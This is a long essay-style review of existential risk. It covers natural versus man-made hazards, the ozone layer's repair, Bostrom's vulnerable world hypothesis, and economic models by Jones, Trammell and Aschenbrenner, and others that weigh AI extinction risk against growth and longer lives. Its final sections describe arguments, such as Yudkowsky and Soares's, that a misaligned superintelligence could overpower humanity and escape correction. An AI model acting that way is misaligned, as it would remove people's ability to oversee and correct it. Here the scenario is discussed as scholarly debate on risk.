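The limit may be less reliable today. In *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review from the University of Cambridge, ÓhÉigeartaigh cites risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that modern civilization has weaknesses early humans did not have. Hunter-gatherers did not depend on power grids or on food from other continents. But humans are now far more numerous and widespread, and astronomers have tracked about 95 percent of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre. This tracking has lowered the estimated chance of such an impact from about 1 in 6,000 in an average century to 1 in 120,000 in the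 next one. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit, which showed that deflection can work.

Deutsch is right that humanity would eventually die out without new technology. For example, ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that lava floods of the kind that contributed to three mass extinctions occur every 20 to 30 million years. But if the limit of 1 in 870,000 a year is right, humanity could still expect to last at least 870,000 years without inventing anything more.

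### Natural and man-made risks

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years from each of the main causes.

| Cause | Ord's estimate | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | Telescope surveys and craters |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | Geological record |
| All natural risks | 1 in 10,000 | Record of human survival and fossils |
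| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Judgment, with climate models |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Judgment, with climate models |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Judgment |
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Judgment |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 | Judgment |

On these figures, people have made the world more than 1,000 times as dangerous to humanity as nature did. Only the figures for natural risks rest mainly on measurement, and even for those, experts can measure how often a disaster happens but must judge whether anyone would survive it. Ord meant the figures for man-made risks to be roughly the right order of magnitude, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it reasonable to assume that they include some guesswork.

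The record of human survival is little help in estimating man-made risks because it is so short. Humans have lived with the atomic bomb for 81 years. By the standard that put the upper limit on natural extinction risk at 1 in 87,000 per year, that rules out only a yearly risk above 1 in 35.

According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, a 2008 survey of specialists put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 19 percent, close to Ord's total, but the specialists, like Ord, were relying on judgment. The philosopher David Thorstad considers Ord's figures for climate change and engineered pandemics too high, and Piers Millett and Snyder-Beattie called extinction from an engineered disease extremely unlikely. In one model of a nuclear war between Russia and the United States, more than five billion people die, mostly from famine, but ÓhÉigeartaigh still thinks such a war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. The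 review concludes that natural extinction risk is extremely low and that the evidence on man-made risk is far less certain.

### The ozone layer

The repair of the ozone layer is probably the best example of people correcting a global mistake. In 1928 chemists working for General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to replace refrigerator gases that could poison people or catch fire. CFCs hardly react with anything, which made them seem ideal but also lets them drift unchanged into the upper atmosphere. Sunlight there breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields life from ultraviolet light.

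Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out this danger in 1974, before anyone had seen the damage. In 1985 British scientists reported that more than a third of the springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had disappeared. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later and tightened it as industry developed substitutes. They have since phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals it controls. A United Nations assessment in 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. According to a NASA simulation, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065 without controls.

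Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, thought this success depended heavily on luck, concluding in his Nobel lecture that "we have been extremely lucky." Atom for atom, bromine destroys ozone almost 100 times as effectively as chlorine. Chlorine is mostly locked in stable compounds, which release it mainly on icy polar clouds, whereas bromine's compounds break up easily everywhere. If industry had developed bromine compounds in place of CFCs, Crutzen said, a catastrophic ozone hole would have opened over the whole world, in every season, in the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause.

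The ozone treaty is good evidence that people can repair slow damage they understand, but how much time they had to understand it depended on a fact of chemistry that nobody had checked. In Crutzen's scenario, the scientists and governments of the 1970s would have been just as competent but would have had far less time. An optimist can reasonably reply that scientists would have investigated much sooner if crops had started failing everywhere, and that a ruined ozone layer might not have killed everyone.

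### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom generalizes from this kind of luck. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some grey (mixed or moderately harmful). Bostrom calls the overall effect so far "overwhelmingly positive". But the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

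His example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If only one person in ten million wanted to destroy a city, today's population would include about 820 such people. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but no one knew that before studying the physics.

The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom describes four ways a technology could then be disastrous:

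1. It makes mass destruction easy for individuals or small groups.
2. It gives powerful states a strong reason to cause mass destruction, for example by making a nuclear first strike safe for the attacker.
3. It rewards huge numbers of people for doing slight damage that adds up to a disaster, as global warming might have done if the climate were far more sensitive.
4. It has a hidden danger, so that people devastate civilization by accident.

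"Devastation" here means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. So the hypothesis could be true even if no technology can cause extinction. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The long run of harmless inventions is weaker evidence against Nick Bostrom's argument than it looks. Suppose one invention in 10,000 is a "black ball", his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. A civilization then has a 90 percent chance of getting through its first 1,000 inventions without drawing one, but a better than even chance of drawing one within 7,000.

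The urn metaphor is misleading in one way, though, because inventions, unlike balls in an urn, affect each other. A virus that would have been a black ball in 1900 might be grey in a world with fast vaccines. Bostrom allows for this by saying that protective technology can close vulnerabilities. So the order in which people invent things matters as well as what they invent.

Most criticism has concerned the remedy. Bostrom thinks that stopping all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, so a general solution would need extremely effective policing and global governance. Stopping individuals from using a black ball could mean constant surveillance of everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes the objection that fear of extinction could be used to justify authoritarian government or pre-emptive war. A state able to stop every would-be bomber could also silence every critic, and might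 last forever, which would be another kind of existential catastrophe. It would also break Deutsch's rule against destroying the means of correcting errors. Bostrom acknowledges that whether such a system would be desirable also depends on other considerations. It might be worth having if the alternative were certain ruin, but nobody could be certain of that before the dangerous technology was invented.

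### State risk, step risk and growth

If some dangerous technologies already exist, halting technological development also carries risk. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risk, which accrues for as long as a condition lasts, from step risk, which people incur once when they move from one condition to another. The first atomic test carried a step risk, and the nuclear arsenals that followed carry a state risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares the two to the dangers of mountaineering, where each day at high altitude is dangerous and so is each stretch of the climb.

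Suppose humanity spends *T* years with a state hazard of *h* per year and takes *n* steps, each with a small risk *s*. Its chance of survival is about

$$e^{-(hT + ns)}.$$

Slowing down makes *T* larger. It does nothing about *ns* unless people use the extra time to make each step safer.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025; current version January 2026) argues that faster growth can reduce the total risk of catastrophe, because it brings protective technology sooner and makes people rich enough to pay for safety. The paper takes the idea that being richer makes ordinary deaths less likely and extends it to extinction. It concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

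An earlier version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper (2024) begins with a world where the yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology. If humanity must pass through a range of technology where the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year, its chance of survival is about 90 percent if the passage takes 100 years and 95 percent if it takes 50. If technology stops advancing within that range, catastrophe is eventually certain. Faster progress improves the chance of survival even if growth raises the hazard at first because, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains, people may face more risk per year but fewer risky years.

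That argument assumes a safer future lies ahead. To explain why one might, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up consumption to reduce risk. A poor society has urgent uses for its money and a less valuable future to protect, so it accepts dangerous technology. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve after similar claims about inequality and pollution.

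In their numerical example, technology grows by 2 percent a year and the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today. The hazard peaks just below 0.2 percent around 2050, when the planner begins to pay for safety, and eventually falls by about 0.4 percent of its value each year. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65 percent. If technology suddenly jumped ahead by ten years, the yearly hazard would immediately rise by 22 percent, but humanity would skip ten years of danger, and its chance of survival would rise to 65.7 percent.

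The result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure as γ. If γ is above 1, the planner's spending on safety grows fast enough to keep total risk finite. If γ is 1 or less, the planner, who gives the distant future less weight than the present, spends too little, and catastrophe is certain eventually. A more cautious society could still have a chance of surviving indefinitely if it held consumption steady and put all further gains into safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the conventional value of 1.5, but conventional estimates aren't based on how societies trade consumption against the risk of extinction.

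Step risk weakens the case for speed. If each new technology carries a fixed risk, developing ten of them in a decade is as dangerous as developing them in a century. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, faster growth can increase total risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes a passage from the current version in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that the safest growth rate in that case may be finite, though still above zero as long as there is any state risk. 2PM still advises executives that risk "is outrun", which is bad advice for anyone already going faster than the safest rate.

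Critics have also questioned whether wealth buys this kind of safety. According to a *Summary* of Thorstad's paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad objected that the 2020 version of the model tied risk to consumption, when the worst dangers plausibly come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner changed the model and believe it now meets the objection. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the first draft, argued that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. This objection is harder to answer because the planner in the model has no rivals. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting failure of policy could reverse their result. In an example they give, safety improves on a set schedule and faster technology outruns it, making catastrophe certain.

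In the model, all technology also speeds up equally, so it doesn't show that speeding up AI alone would be safe. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) recommends Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and hastening protective ones. State risk still matters to any decision about delaying AI. Suppose other dangers carry a state risk of 0.1 percent a year, and AI would end them as soon as it arrived. Someone who cared only about preventing extinction should then accept a year's delay if it cut the step risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points.

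### Is falling mortality evidence about extinction?

Mortality can fall a long way while the risk of extinction rises. If the natural limit of 1 in 870,000 a year was the whole extinction hazard in 1800, and if Ord's 1 in 6 per century is right today and all of it is extinction risk, then the extinction hazard has risen about 1,600-fold, to 0.18 percent a year. Adding this to today's mortality hazard, with the constant-rate formula, lowers life expectancy from 73 years to about 65, which is still more than twice the figure for 1800. On these assumptions, technology has greatly benefited individuals, but the species could expect to last only about 550 years at the current rate, compared with 870,000 before.

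Mortality statistics would not show the change either, because an extinction that hasn't happened adds no deaths to them. If Ord's figure had applied every year since 1945, humanity would have had an 86 percent chance of reaching 2026, compared with nearly 100 percent if the hazard were negligible. Survival is therefore only weak evidence for a negligible hazard, favouring it by a ratio of 100 to 86. The rise in life expectancy adds almost no further evidence, because vaccines and clean water would have saved the same people in either case.

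The record does provide some indirect evidence, since mortality fell partly because people noticed what was killing them and did something about it. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the politician and economist Andrew Leigh, gives the example of early cities and factories, which raised death rates until growth paid for sanitation and safer workplaces. This is a reason to expect people to deal with dangers that kill some of them first, including many of the dangers of AI. But Leigh adds that markets reward average gains much better than they price rare catastrophes, so the companies that make life safer on average may have little incentive to prevent a disaster that has never happened. Falling mortality is almost no evidence of safety from a technology that could kill everyone without first killing a smaller number of people.

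## 2023 to 2025: economic models that weigh extinction against longer lives

In 2023 the Stanford economist Charles Jones used standard economic models to ask how large a risk of extinction people should accept for the benefits of advanced AI. If AI only made people richer, the acceptable risk was usually a few percent. If it also doubled life expectancy, the acceptable risk rose above 25 percent. Much of the debate since has been about whether longer lives can be weighed against extinction in this way.

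### The value of a year of life

Jones used the value of a statistical life to compare money with the risk of death, as Posner had for the Brookhaven collider. US agencies set this value at roughly $10 million when they write safety rules. It describes how people trade money against small risks, not against certain death. Hardly anyone could pay $10 million to avoid dying, and few would agree to die for that sum.

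In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) divided $10 million by the 40 years that a typical 40-year-old has left, which values a year of life at $250,000. Americans consumed about $40,000 each per year, so a year of life was worth about six years of consumption, a ratio Jones called *v*.

### How long to run a dangerous machine

In Jones's first model, an AI system raises everyone's consumption by a fraction *g* for each year it runs, and each year it has a chance δ of killing everyone. Society decides how long to run it. For simplicity, all the growth and danger arrive at once.

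Let *u* be the benefit a person gets from a year of life with consumption *c*, and *u*′ the benefit of one more dollar. Running the system for another year gives each person *gc* more dollars, worth *gcu*′. It also costs them *u* with probability δ. Another year is therefore worth it as long as

$$\delta\,u(c) < g\,c\,u'(c), \qquad \text{or} \qquad v = \frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)} < \frac{g}{\delta}.$$

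The number of people and the length of the future multiply both sides equally, so they cancel.

Jones tried 10 percent growth with a 1 percent hazard, a figure he called "completely made up". The limit is then 10 and *v* is 6 today, so society should switch the system on and run it until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If the hazard is 2 percent, the limit is 5, and society should never switch it on.

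How soon *v* reaches 10 depends on γ, which measures both how quickly extra consumption loses its value and how averse people are to gambling with their income. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. With γ at 1, society runs the system for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a 33 percent chance of extinction. With γ at 2, society stops after four and a half years, when it is 57 percent richer and has accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction.

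The difference is so large because, if γ is above 1, there is a limit to how much consumption can improve a life. With γ at 2, a year of life today scores 6 on Jones's scale and a year with infinite consumption scores 7. More consumption could therefore make life at most a sixth better, while extinction would take away all of it. But Houlden (2024), an online essay extending Jones's models, cites the economist Philip Trammell's point that new products may raise the limit, since even infinite wealth could not have bought modern medicine 1,000 years ago.

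The rule also implies that the risk people should accept depends on their wealth. With γ at 2, the average American should tolerate a hazard of up to 1.7 percent a year for 10 percent growth, but someone who consumes half as much should tolerate up to 4 percent. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), Jones added that the entrepreneurs who build AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person, who would also die if the gamble failed.

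### Longer life and extinction in the same units

The second model, which Jones also published in a journal in 2024, replaces the yearly hazard with a one-time extinction risk when society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years by the constant-rate formula. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite immediately (a "singularity"). Mortality either stays the same or halves, and halving it doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the largest extinction risk, in percent, at which adopting AI is still worthwhile.

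| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 | 57 | 93 | 95 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 29 | 7.1 | 30.4 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 26.5 | 2.6 | 26.9 |

For γ of 2 or 3, halving mortality matters far more than infinite wealth. Jones attributes this to mortality and extinction risk being "in the same units". Jones (2025) makes the same point in a set of slides: "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I." Extra consumption adds little once utility nears its upper limit, but a year of life gained is worth as much as a year lost to extinction.

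A short calculation gives nearly the whole effect. Suppose people discount future years at a rate *r*, on top of their mortality hazard. A life with hazard *m* is then worth 1/(*r* + *m*) years. If AI lowers the hazard from *m*₀ to *m*₁ and does nothing else, the largest acceptable risk δ satisfies

$$\frac{1-\delta}{r+m_1} = \frac{1}{r+m_0}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \delta = \frac{m_0-m_1}{r+m_0}.$$

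Jones set *r* at 1 percent, so halving mortality from 1 percent to 0.5 percent raises discounted life expectancy from 50 years to 67, which justifies an extinction risk of up to 25 percent. The extra income adds a little more, which gives the figures of 26.5 and 29 percent.

The weak point in Jones's model is the doubling of life expectancy. Jones suggested that an AI that could speed up growth so much might also cure cancer and heart disease. But an adult's risk of death roughly doubles every eight years, so halving it at every age would make a person of 68 about as safe as a person of 60 is now. That would add about eight years to a life, rather than the 100 Jones assumed. For someone with 40 years left, eight more years would justify an extinction risk of 8/48, or about 17 percent, even without discounting. Reaching Jones's 200 years would require slowing ageing itself, a possibility that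 Bostrom's 2026 surgery model explores further.

Jones (2026) argued in a talk called *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that AI's large benefits will come slowly, because tasks that remain hard to automate hold back progress, but that its harms could come quickly. If mortality halved only after 20 years, the 25 percent would fall to about 18 percent.

### Why patience can favour the gamble

In Jones's model, if AI doesn't affect mortality, someone who cares more about the distant future should accept less risk from AI. When he lowered *r* from 1 percent to −0.45 percent, the acceptable risk for a singularity fell from 7.1 to 3.1 percent with γ at 2, and from 2.6 to 0.9 percent with γ at 3. The acceptable risk approaches zero as the weight on the future increases.

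But when AI also halved mortality, the acceptable risk rose from about 30 percent to 91 percent, which Jones called a surprise. The formula above gives the same answer, since 0.5/0.55 is 91 percent, but it doesn't explain how a discount rate can be negative.

The explanation is population growth. Jones's planner adds up the welfare of everyone alive in each year, including people not yet born, so *r* is the planner's discount rate minus the birth rate. If births are 0.45 percent of the population each year and deaths are 1 percent, the population shrinks by 0.55 percent a year. A planner who doesn't discount at all then counts about 180 years of future human life for each person now alive. Halving mortality slows the decline to 0.05 percent a year and raises the total to 2,000 years. This planner would accept a 91 percent chance of extinction in exchange for halving mortality, because the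 future would hold 11 times as much life if humanity survived.

Most of that life belongs to additional people. The calculation uses only the difference between birth and death rates, so raising the birth rate by half a percentage point would justify the same 91 percent risk even if no one lived longer. If birth rates fell by half a point as lives lengthened, the acceptable risk would drop back to 3.1 percent or 0.9 percent. The result is a poor guide to what longer lives are worth, because longevity could easily change how many children people have.

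Jones saw part of this problem and offered a second example, in which the same number of people are born each year and each lives for a fixed time. Doubling that time doubles the population, and a utilitarian who doesn't discount would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction for it. That risk is well below 91 percent but still enormous. In Jones's main model, someone with a person-affecting view who doesn't discount would also accept up to 50 percent, because existing people would live twice as long, and this result requires no assumption about births.

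Houlden adds population growth to Jones's first model. If the AI also makes the population grow by a fraction *n* a year, the limit on *v* becomes *g*/(δ − *n*). An AI that each year adds 1 percent to the population and has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone is then worth running forever, although humanity would have less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 500 years of it. Houlden compares this to a known problem with maximizing expected welfare, which requires repeatedly taking a fifty-fifty bet between extinction and slightly more than doubling total welfare, until extinction is practically certain.

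### Ten percent of people, or everyone with a ten percent chance

At the end of *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones points out that all these results assume a planner who is indifferent between the death of 10 percent of the population and a 10 percent chance of human extinction. The planner is indifferent because each person faces a 10 percent chance of dying either way. Jones notes that many people feel the two should not be equivalent, and that acting on this feeling could lower the acceptable risks.

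For a purely selfish person, it is hard to dispute that a 10 percent chance of extinction is equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people. Jones's planner also counts future generations, and for that planner the equivalence holds only because the model's population never recovers. If 820 million people died tomorrow, the survivors would have births and deaths at the same rates as before, so the population would be 10 percent smaller in every later year than it would otherwise have been. A tenth of the future population would be lost, which is the same expected loss as a 10 percent chance of losing all of it.

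Real populations can rebound after a disaster. If this one returned to its former size within a century, most of the later future would be intact, while a 10 percent chance of extinction would still reduce the expected value of that future by a tenth. Extinction risk is then worse by the planner's own standards, even without any special concern for the species. This is Parfit's point about survivors, and it is strongest when the planner gives the distant future a lot of weight. If the planner discounts the future heavily, the years after the recovery count for little and Jones's assumption is a fair approximation.

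### Individual and shared risk

Economists call a risk idiosyncratic if it strikes people separately, like cancer, and aggregate if it strikes everyone together. Growiec and Prettner used the difference to work out how much people discount the future. A selfish person discounts for both the mortality hazard *m* and the extinction hazard *M*. The head of a family that replaces its dead, and values descendants' lives equally, discounts only for *M*. A benefit due in *t* years is worth

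$$(1-M)^t(1-m)^t \ \text{to the selfish person, and} \qquad (1-M)^t \ \text{to the family.}$$

Suppose a project will produce a benefit of 100 in 50 years. The table shows its value today.

| Mortality hazard *m* | Extinction hazard *M* | Selfish person | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.1% | 27 | 95 |
| 3.4% | 0.1% | 17 | 95 |
| 2.5% | 1% | 17 | 61 |

An extra 0.9 points of danger lowers the project's value to the selfish person by the same amount whichever source it comes from, but lowers its value to the family only if the danger is extinction. Growiec and Prettner quote the economist Arthur Robson, who found that natural selection similarly favours a gamble that individuals take separately over one they all take together, even when each individual's odds are the same.

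In the gene-based version of the model, births only partly make up for deaths, because a child carries half of each parent's genes. A family that merely replaces its dead therefore still discounts somewhat for ordinary mortality. A grieving family might object to the whole comparison, because a new baby doesn't compensate anyone for losing a parent. The model adds up welfare but leaves out attachment to particular people, so it understates how bad ordinary death is. This omission doesn't affect the conclusion that extinction also removes the people who would have been born later.

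### Does fear of extinction weaken the case for preventing it?

Growiec and Prettner concluded from this that the more likely people think extinction is, the less patient they become and the less they invest in the future, including in preventing extinction. They allow an exception if people are convinced that a particular measure would lower the risk.

The first part is right for a project like a sea wall, which is worth less if nobody may be around to use it. But preventing extinction also makes a future more likely, and this second effect is often larger. Consider a measure that would permanently halve the extinction hazard, and compare its benefit when people believe the hazard is 0.1 percent with its benefit when they believe it is 1 percent:

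- A selfish person with a mortality hazard of 2.5 percent gains about nine months of life expectancy at the lower hazard and 4.7 years at the higher one.
- A family that replaces its dead and has no other reason for impatience gains 1,000 expected years at the lower hazard and only 100 at the higher one.
- If that family also discounts at 5 percent a year, about the rate Growiec and Prettner report for macroeconomic models, its gain is about two months at the lower hazard and a year and a half at the higher one.

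So the paradox affects people who are extremely patient and believe the danger will last forever. Selfish people and ordinarily impatient planners have more reason to act when the danger is greater, at least over this range. The same is true of anyone facing a step risk. If AI is dangerous only while people first develop it, halving a 2 percent risk saves twice as many expected lives as halving a 1 percent risk, because the future is equally long in both cases.

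In *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), the same economists similarly calculate that a benevolent planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction from AI. If the risk could not be eliminated, the planner might prefer not to build transformative AI at all, unless the benefits of consumption had no ceiling, as with Jones's γ of 1. Even then, the planner would pay a lot for safety.

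*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that models like Jones's assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people and leave out its incentives to harm or help them. Accounting for those incentives could change δ, but not the trade-off between δ and longer life.

### Waiting for safer AI

Jones's comparisons also depend on what happens if society doesn't use AI, because people who will get richer anyway have less reason to take the risk. In his first model, growth stops when society stops using the AI. Houlden added 2 percent growth without AI and spread the danger over time. With γ close to 1, the best length of time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15, which lowers the total chance of extinction from about 31 percent to 14 percent.

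The state risk from existing technology is a reason to accept more risk from AI that could end it, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that models of this kind usually leave it out. With Jones's discounting and mortality, an AI that only ended a background extinction hazard of 0.1 percent a year would justify a one-time risk of up to 4.8 percent, almost the same risk that Jones's planner with γ at 2 would accept for 10 percent growth.

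The models so far compare AI at a fixed risk with no AI, and leave out the obvious alternative of waiting until AI is safer, as Jones acknowledged. Houlden modelled that alternative, assuming that running AI produces 30 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction, and that a six-month pause lowers that chance to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In most cases, the pause did more harm than good because it delayed the growth. It helped only if γ was low and either the planner discounted the future lightly or the pause achieved the larger cut in risk. In those cases it raised the value of the future by up to 3.3 percent, while the losses in other cases were around 0.4 percent.

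Houlden next let society choose the length of the pause, with the yearly risk falling by about 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. At the slower rate, a five-year pause would lower the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.6 percent, and a 13-year pause would lower it to 0.27 percent. In the original results, planners with a higher γ did best with no pause, which was odd because these planners most want to avoid extinction. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, which had searched for the best pause near its starting point and missed better ones further away. With the corrected code, some planners should pause after all, so the original table is no reason to think that cautious people should hurry.

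Even the corrected version assumes that waiting makes AI safer. Houlden warns that a pause would do this only if people spent the time on safety research. A pause could also reveal whether AI is dangerous at all, which might be worth more than any of the gains in the model.

### How much to spend on safety

In a second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumed that AI development would continue and asked how much society should spend to make it safer. He began by comparing the risk with COVID-19. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount, so the comparison shows only that people have made sacrifices on this scale.

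His second argument uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is roughly 5 or 6 percent of GDP a year. The budget is this large even though the calculation treats extinction as ordinary mortality and counts only the lives of people already alive.

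But $100,000 is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk, and money might remove only part of it. Jones therefore built a model with these baseline assumptions:

1. AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, once, in ten years' time.
2. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk.
3. Spending one full year's GDP would eliminate half of what can be eliminated.

Jones calculated that it was best to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for the decade, which would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. When he also counted one future generation the size of the present population, the best spending level rose to 29.5 percent. He then ran the selfish version 10 million times with different assumptions, including extinction risks from 0 to 2 percent. The best spending level averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of runs and zero in 33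 percent, where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

The baseline answer, spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years, fails a simple check. It would cost each American about $134,000, four times the benefit: cutting the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The March 2025 draft appears to mix its units, measuring spending in ten-year periods and the value of life in single years. With both in years, the first dollar of spending buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best selfish budget under the baseline assumptions is zero.

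With matching units, the same model again recommends spending if the risk is larger. At a 5 percent chance of extinction, the median answer AI researchers gave for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, it recommends spending about 8 percent of GDP a year. At the original 1 percent risk, it recommends about 5 percent of GDP if one future generation is counted. Whether future people count therefore matters more than Jones suggests when he says self-interest alone is enough to justify the spending.

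A smaller budget is much easier to defend. In his 2026 talk, Jones said it was easy to justify spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1 percent of American GDP. That is about $300 per American each year, or $3,000 over a decade. At $10 million per life, the spending pays for itself if safety research lowers the risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points, which is about a thirtieth of a 1 percent risk. Nobody knows whether $100 billion a year would do that, but the reduction needed is much smaller than the 0.33 points that Jones's larger budget was supposed to achieve.

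The dollar value placed on a life is also open to dispute. Gans reports in *i think we will be ok* that the economist Judith Chevalier inferred a value of about $750,000 per life from what society spends on protection from asteroids. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk would be worth $7,500 per person instead of $100,000. Her estimate has the same weakness as Starr's method, because low spending on asteroids may reflect governments' neglect of rare disasters rather than their citizens' preferences.

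Chevalier nevertheless accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), a discussion of Jones's paper, Chevalier points out that Jones doesn't say who would pay, and suggests that each national government could contribute in proportion to its GDP. Each would have a reason to let the others pay, because safety research in one country protects everyone. AI companies have a similar problem. Jones told Gilson (2026) that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each races because slowing down alone would not remove the danger. He suggested funding safety research with a tax on the chips used to train AI.

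## 2023 to 2026: would advanced AI leave mistakes correctable?

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who made modern AI possible. Opponents soon replied that people had many times panicked about new technologies that turned out well. That argument depends on people still being able to correct their mistakes if AI becomes much more powerful.

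### The argument from past alarms

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen (2023) argued that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, had set off a moral panic in which a possibly legitimate concern grew into hysteria. He granted that many beneficial technologies had also led to bad outcomes. But he saw no danger of AI turning on humanity, because it is "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology."

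The computer scientist Andrew Ng (2023), in *Existential Risk?*, was more tentative. He thought AI was already saving lives through better healthcare and safer cars, and he couldn't see how it would cause extinction. He pointed to a website that collects old alarms, such as the fear that elevators cause brain fever. But he respected some of the people who had signed the statement, so he felt obliged to keep an open mind and arranged to talk to people who might explain the danger.

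Neither of them set the argument out step by step, but it seems to go like this:

1. People predicted disaster from earlier technologies, and it didn't happen.
2. Those technologies did cause some harm, but people noticed it and fixed it.
3. People will also be able to notice and fix the harm that AI causes.
4. So AI will probably do much more good than harm, and it won't cause extinction.

The argument assumes that people will be able to fix AI's harms. Without that assumption, the history of elevators and cars is very weak evidence about a technology that might prevent repairs. Andreessen defends the assumption by saying that people control AI, but his opponents doubt that people would keep control.

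Some past warnings about technology were right. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson correctly warned that leaded petrol would slowly poison the public. The last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021. People could correct that mistake, like the damage to the ozone layer, because they survived it, noticed it, agreed to act and could still switch to something else. An advanced AI might remove any of these four conditions.

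Alarm about AI has come and gone several times. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, counted at least one wave a year since 2023 and described the latest as a panic over "rogue synthetic minds". These false alarms are a good reason to distrust predictions of imminent disaster, but they are weaker evidence about systems nobody has built yet.

Experts seem to disagree mostly about how AI will behave, and much less about how bad extinction would be. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down statements about AI by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, then compared 7,526 pairs of conflicting arguments about existential risk. On average, 40 percent of the root disagreements were about cause and effect, 26 percent were about forecasts, and 11 percent were about values. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun said that countermeasures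 have always followed technological breakthroughs, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said that an existential risk allows no second chance. Guests on one technology podcast may share more values than the public does, so the figures may not hold for everyone.

### Surviving the first failure

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humanity will get only one try at aligning a superintelligence. In their account, engineers build a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well, not by writing down its goals, and nobody can reliably read its goals from those numbers. Engineers can test systems that are too weak to overpower humanity, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a system will eventually be strong enough to do so. The methods that seemed to work on weaker systems must then work the first time under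 new conditions, because a serious failure would kill the people who might have fixed it.

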